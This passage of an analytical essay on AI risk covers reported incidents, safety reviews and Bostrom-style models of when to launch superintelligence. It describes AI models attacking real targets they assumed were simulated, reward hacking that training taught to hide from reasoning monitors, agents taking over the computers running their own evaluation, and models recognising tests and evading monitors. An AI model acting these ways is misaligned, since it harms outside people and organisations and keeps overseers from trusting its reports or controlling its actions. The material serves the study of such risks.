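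Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. Researchers then showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the targets were real. The researchers also restarted the run from several points and strengthened the signs that it was not a simulation. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of what it believed.

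Mythos 5 did stop, which is some evidence against complete indifference. But concern is poor protection if any convenient doubt can override it, and a more capable system would be better at finding doubts. Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond completing their exercises, or that they tried to hide what they had done. This behavior resembles the most likely cause of extinction in Greenblatt's account, in which AI systems kill people as a side effect of industrial growth, rather than a secret plot against humanity.

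Two other models were more responsive. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead with the attack significantly less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

How often this happens depends heavily on the situation. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six attacks, or one in 23,500 runs. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43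 runs, or 21%. A model's average behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in the situations that matter most.

Training seems to help. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test researchers had kept out of the training. This is good evidence that developers can change how models behave, though 30% is still high if the models would do the same in a real network.

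### What METR made of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, undetected misalignment that appeared in most situations. The company gave four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the new models, and its tests of them. It stated the conclusion of each argument less strongly than the overall conclusion.

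Several weak arguments that a model is safe can combine into a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose each argument triples the odds that the model is safe. Four independent arguments would multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81. But if all four relied on tests that a misaligned model could pass, together they might raise the odds little more than one argument would.

METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. The reviewers attributed this mainly to its models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect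 a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their main reason for reassurance disappears as models become more capable, so it is of little use for predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

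### Training for high scores

Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores. Developers give a model tasks, grade its work and reinforce whatever behavior earned a good grade. If cheating sometimes earns a better grade than honest work, they reinforce cheating. Penalties discourage only the cheating that graders notice, so they can teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

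A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts at some hard tasks are honest, 9% are crude cheats and 1% are subtle cheats. Honest attempts get full marks 50% of the time, crude cheats 10% and subtle cheats 80%. If each round of training makes every approach more or less common in proportion to its success, crude cheats will have practically vanished after ten rounds, but the share of subtle cheats will be

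(0.01 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.90 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 55%.

A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid describes, provides experimental evidence for this pattern. The researchers penalized models during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

A system that pursues high scores might eventually seek control over whoever awards them. Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that an agent that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control of that reward, which means preventing people from interfering. Christiano sees an early version of this in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted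 AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

Those are large exceptions. Mowshowitz, who broadly shares Christiano's fears, lists several ways such an incident could end well. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or hold back because of the risks. People might also notice in time to reverse the damage. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical and finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own.

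The strongest objection is to the first step of Christiano's argument. Training that rewards high scores need not produce a model that cares only about scores, just as evolution rewarded having descendants but produced people who care about music and their friends. The result also depends on the tasks. In the example above, if honest attempts got full marks 80% of the time, subtle cheats would stay at about 1%. Developers can reduce the problem by removing tasks that reward cheating, which Anthropic says it is trying to do. When Anthropic examined its own training, it found some biased reasoning. One would expect such reasoning to increase during training if it were directly rewarded, but it did not.

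This reply becomes weaker as AI takes on harder work, because people can't reliably remove flawed tasks once they can no longer tell whether an answer is good. Even so, a system that wants high scores could also care slightly about people, and Christiano himself thinks training might leave a little kindness in place. Such a system might take over and still let people live.

### If later systems stop imitating people

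Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has a different reason to doubt that today's friendly behaviour will last. In early 2026 he told Shapira, in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, that he expects and fears a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. Companies already use some reinforcement learning to train language models, but the models start by imitating human writing. A system that learned almost entirely from reward would learn considerate behaviour only if the reward favoured it.

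People learn from rewards too, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the human brain's own reward function, which makes people want to be nice to their friends and to impress others. An AI without anything similar could be extremely good at getting what it wanted and care no more about people than a sociopath does. On this view, studying Claude's character is a poor way to predict how a superintelligence would behave, because the two would have learned their goals in different ways.

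Cohen lists three ways to weaken an AI's incentive to seize control of its reward: training it to imitate people, making it care only about the near future, or making it pessimistic about what might go wrong. All three seem to make systems less capable, so a company that used them could fall behind competitors that didn't. Cohen concludes that countries would probably need to coordinate.

However, superintelligence might arrive before any such shift. Byrnes told Shapira that he works much less on language models than most safety researchers do, and language models have since made major discoveries in mathematics. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, the first one would probably be developed from today's language models. It might still have learned much more from reward than they have, because companies can gradually increase that part of training. Researchers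 can measure how much imitated concern remains after each increase.

Byrnes's own research also suggests a possible solution. He spent years studying how the brain produces social instincts, and is now trying to apply what he learned to designing reward functions for AI. If evolution could produce a reward function that makes most people care about others, engineers might be able to write one too. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a system much more capable than its designers.

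### Testing a system that recognises tests

Testers need to know whether a model recognised its tests before they use its clean record to predict how a superintelligence would behave. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is only pretending to care, in which case it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly whenever it doesn't. The model then passes 84 tests in a row, as one that really cared would. The table shows how likely the testers should still think it is that the model is pretending.

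| Share of tests that a pretending model would recognise | Chance that it would pass all 84 | Remaining chance that the model is pretending |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

In the first row, 84 passes are almost conclusive, while in the last even a million would be worthless. Models seem to be moving towards the last row. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good results less informative, but they don't show that the model is hiding bad intentions.

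Bad results can mislead too, since a model that attacks a fake company because it has correctly recognised a simulation might leave a real one alone. Researchers can try to tell whether a model behaved badly only because it recognised the test, either by varying how real the test looks or by examining the network's internal activity. Anthropic did both with Mythos 5, and in the internal activity it found weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. These methods can uncover particular failures, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exist, especially if the system understands the methods better than the researchers do.

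In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the company's tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their raw evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

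Trends across many models could help show whether concern for people lasts as capability grows. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased from the Claude 4 models to its latest ones, so more capable models do not always behave worse. But Mythos 5 was an outlier, and the company had found no sign of misalignment that severe in its checks before release. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Even a smooth trend would come from models that had no realistic chance of taking over, and testers cannot safely give a model that chance to see what it does.

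## How long to wait: lives lost to delay against the risk of building early

Developing better tests of whether AI systems care about people will take time, and people will keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when extra safety stops being worth the wait. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, simulations and trade between superintelligences.

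Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but the disease will do so eventually, and waiting for a better surgeon is dangerous too. He thinks Russian roulette is a bad comparison because anyone who refuses to play is safe.

### Now or never

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. Bostrom assumes medicine developed with superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who kept that rate forever would live about 1,400 years on average.

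If a launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 97%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The figure also assumes that everyone gets the medicine. One reader of the paper asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. The average would rise from 40 years to 40.0005, and the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 80,000. Who owns the machines therefore matters a great deal even to someone who cares only about length of life.

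Here *x* is the risk of extinction, not of a takeover. Bostrom adds that if many people would survive a misaligned superintelligence, the highest tolerable chance of building one might be 100%. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all people. If the survivors got the same medicine, even a certain takeover would give people an average of 700 years of life, though they would lose control of their future. Other readers objected that the calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

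### The waiting rule

People can also wait while researchers make a launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one, so a person who survives the launch can expect to live another 1/*m*₁ years. Let *p* be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and *k* the rate at which safety research reduces *p*.

Each year of waiting improves the chance of surviving the launch by about *kp*, which is worth *kp*/*m*₁ years of life. People also get to live through the year itself. But each of them has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years they could have expected from it. The gain and the loss are equal when

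*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁,

which rearranges to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls to it. If safety research achieves nothing, *k* is zero and the rule gives 97% again.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year. Then *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and *k* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The best moment to launch is when the risk reaches

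0.0243 / 0.1304 ≈ 18.6%,

which takes

ln(0.5 / 0.186) / 0.105 ≈ 9.4 years.

Bostrom derives the same rule in his appendix by finding the launch date that maximises expected lifespan, and his table of waiting times also gives 9.4 years. Launching immediately would give people 700 years on average, and waiting would give them about 910.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
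|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the first row is a correction of a misprint in Bostrom's table, which a reader found by rebuilding the model. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

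These waits are too short because they assume a yearly death risk of 1 in 40. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million, because most people die late in life. At the real rate of about 0.8%, the example's launch threshold drops from 18.6% to about 6%, and the wait grows to almost 20 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1.2% a year the wait would be about 16 years, so the original wait is still around 40% too short.

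### Impatience, better lives and the worst-off

Many people care less about years further in the future. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth 18. The break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. The table shows how discounting and other changes affect the example in which a 50% risk falls by 10% a year.

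| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, but ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| Twice as good, but extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years |

A better life after launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. With the 3% discount, people should wait while the risk is above 34% even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Impatience lengthens the wait when superintelligence offers only extra years in the distant future, but shortens it when life would improve greatly straight away.

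People's interests conflict in ways these averages don't show. Under the waiting rule, someone with six years left to live should accept any risk below about 61%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would bring, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting until middle age if only length of life mattered.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. On average, people in poor countries are younger but still have fewer years left to live.

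Someone could instead favour a longer wait because they think that 70 years make a full life and that the young have the strongest claim to reach that age. Bostrom answers that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

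### Why a short pause near the end does best

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the system they are trying to make safe. Before then, they can study only its weaker predecessors. He illustrates this with a risk that falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for five years after that, and then at 2%.

A 50% risk would drop to 35% in those first few months and to 26% after 1.3 years. Another year would remove only about 1.3 percentage points, so 1.3 years is the best pause on the assumptions in the table's last row. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system were still five years away and safety research progressed at only 5% a year until then, people would do best to build it immediately, if they could, and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

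The advice to hurry depends on Bostrom's assumption that there will be a burst of progress at the end. If researchers learned little more from the finished system than from its predecessors, hurrying would only give them less time.

Testing could improve on a fixed pause, because people could launch early if the results were good and wait longer if they were bad. In one of Bostrom's examples, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. Tests are less useful if the system recognises them, and useless if nobody is willing to act on a bad result.

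The best pause would also be longer if medical advances had already cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. In the example, it would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 for people who discount the future less. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, even though they matter so much. Others suggested preserving the bodies of people who die so that a later civilisation could revive them. Bostrom agreed that preservation or better medicine would justify a slower approach, but noted that hardly anyone has chosen to be preserved and that research on ageing has been slow.

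### A lottery with the same odds

One reader compared Bostrom's gamble, which accepts a 97% chance that everyone dies, to a deal with the same arithmetic in which people let 97% of humanity be killed for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan under the deal is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than 40, yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because the 3% who survive the deal could at least have children.

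Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out how unequally people would share the extra years. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing technology to progress. The reader answered that high risks are acceptable under the more elaborate models too. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people following the waiting rule would still launch at a 32% risk.

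The lottery is a strong objection to choosing whatever maximises life expectancy, but a weaker argument for waiting, since people also die during a delay. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that launches a superintelligence actively imposes the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's critique of Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, centers on consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He considers Bostrom's failure to mention consent shockingly elitist. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

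Häggström was surprised that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, since Bostrom helped make extinction risk a serious subject. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the impersonal view for future work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed while denying that he recommends it, and fears that policymakers will use the paper to justify racing ahead.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the related point that a patient decides whether to have surgery, whereas in Bostrom's paper a planner effectively decides for everyone by adding up years of life. Bostrom answered that patients also benefit from knowing the odds, and that someone can calculate them without claiming the right to decide. He sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics. He also accepted that people would probably quote the paper as a general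 argument for acceleration.

### What people would give up for the future

People now alive may want humanity to continue after they die, so a calculation based on their interests should arguably include that wish. One reader was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Another cited a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That reader also pointed to falling birth rates, but people who have few children can still want humanity to continue.

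The wish doesn't have to be strong to matter. A reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years:

| | Selfish choice | Giving up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 months | 11 years |
| Expected years of life | 1,120 | 1,008 |
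| Risk of extinction at launch | 18.6% | 6.3% |

People can lower the risk considerably by giving up a little life expectancy, because expected lifespan changes little around the best launch date while the risk keeps falling. If they were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, they should wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table where they should launch at all. His preference for short delays therefore depends heavily on people having almost no concern for later generations.

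### Counting everyone who might come later

On an impersonal view, much longer delays can be worthwhile. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figure for the shrinking of the reachable universe makes the trade even more favourable. At a loss of one part in 5 billion a year, it would take

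0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million years

to lose 1% of it.

Waiting forever would still be a mistake, because something else might wipe people out first. Damon Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom summarises, balances that danger against the progress of safety research. If *h* is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from another cause, and superintelligence would remove that danger, people should launch when

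*p* = *h* / (*h* + *k*).

This rule is almost the same as the person-affecting rule, with human extinction in place of a person's death. If *h* is 0.1%, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should drop to 0.9% before anyone launches. That takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's basic model. The reachable universe would shrink by less than one part in 100 million in that time.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his basic model, using AI raises incomes at a yearly rate *g* but carries a yearly extinction risk *δ*. People can stop using it at any time and keep the incomes they have reached. They should stop when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times what they spend in a year. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they eventually reach that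 point.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's spending today. That ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten. If an extra dollar is half as valuable to someone twice as rich, this takes 40 years, by which time incomes would have grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction would be 33%. If the extra dollar is only a quarter as valuable to someone twice as rich, people should stop after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%.

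The same planner can therefore be reckless or cautious, depending on how quickly extra wealth loses value to people. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI makes them live longer, since a longer life is still valuable to someone who already has plenty of money. So whether superintelligence can stop ageing matters in both his model and Bostrom's.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

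In 2026, several people who expect superintelligence soon proposed ways to delay it. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants the two countries to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with companies in several countries developing AI gradually instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants the companies to disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

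Under this plan, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group wants growth and abundance, but that people can enjoy them only if they avoid the risks.

Christiano, who sees a serious risk of an AI takeover within a year, wants companies to pause work on better AI algorithms until their security and alignment are good enough to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date.

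*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a milder slowdown. Amodei says he changed his mind in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

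Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has already agreed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insists China must not overtake the United States and its allies. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

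We can compare these delays with the risk of building early by counting lives. The table uses today's death rate and a population of 8 billion.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's year or two | 62–124 million | 0.8–1.6 percentage points |
| AI Futures Project's ten years | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points |
| Christiano's pause, with no fixed length | 62 million a year | 0.8 percentage points a year |

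Smaller cuts in risk than these would justify the delays, because even a friendly superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% could easily believe that ten years of careful work would cut it by 8 points. If the risk is only 5%, a cut of 8 points is impossible, but someone with that estimate might still support Amodei's shorter delay.

Critics doubt that AI companies can be trusted to slow themselves down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead other companies towards better safety by staying at the front also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

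Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay, but Musk said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Holding abilities back would delay benefits such as new medicines, while companies could still use their best models to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

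Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. By November, though, the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and recommended measures similar to the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan.

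### How a pause could backfire

A pause could increase the danger as well as postpone the benefits. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work could move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. Governments might also build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system afterwards.

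A temporary pause could also become permanent. Decision-makers are rarely very old or very sick, so each new group of them might prefer to wait a little longer. In the basic example, where waiting gives people 910 years on average and launching at once gives them 700, the pause is still better unless the chance that it never ends is above

(910 − 700) / (910 − 40) ≈ 24%.

That leaves a fair amount of room for mistakes, though less for someone who expects the pause to achieve little.

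One reader replied that many of these describe a pause that failed rather than reasons not to try one. The reader argued that a proper agreement would also cover chips and algorithms, and that controlling large data centres need not be harder than controlling nuclear material, which hasn't led to global tyranny. This is reasonable as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, but if better algorithms eventually let it run on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban would have to be much more intrusive.

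The dangers also depend on who pauses. A company in the lead could pause alone until a rival caught up. This would need no new laws and could hardly last forever, but Bostrom thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead. That lead could cover the 3.6 months of fastest safety progress in his example, but not the full 1.3 years. A government could impose a longer pause on every company in its country, though with a greater risk of bureaucracy or abuse of power. An international agreement could last longest, but it would need reliable inspections and would be the hardest to end if it became a permanent ban.

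Theft is a particular problem for a pause near the end of development. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would leak or steal the system or the methods behind it. As Mowshowitz notes, the company would then be in a close race with a thief who might be less careful, and waiting would be too risky.

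The pause that does best in Bostrom's model also leaves the most for thieves to steal. Christiano also doubts that companies can assess risk well enough to know when to stop. A company following Bostrom's advice would need to improve both its security and its risk assessments before building the system, and Christiano would pause now to give it time to do so.
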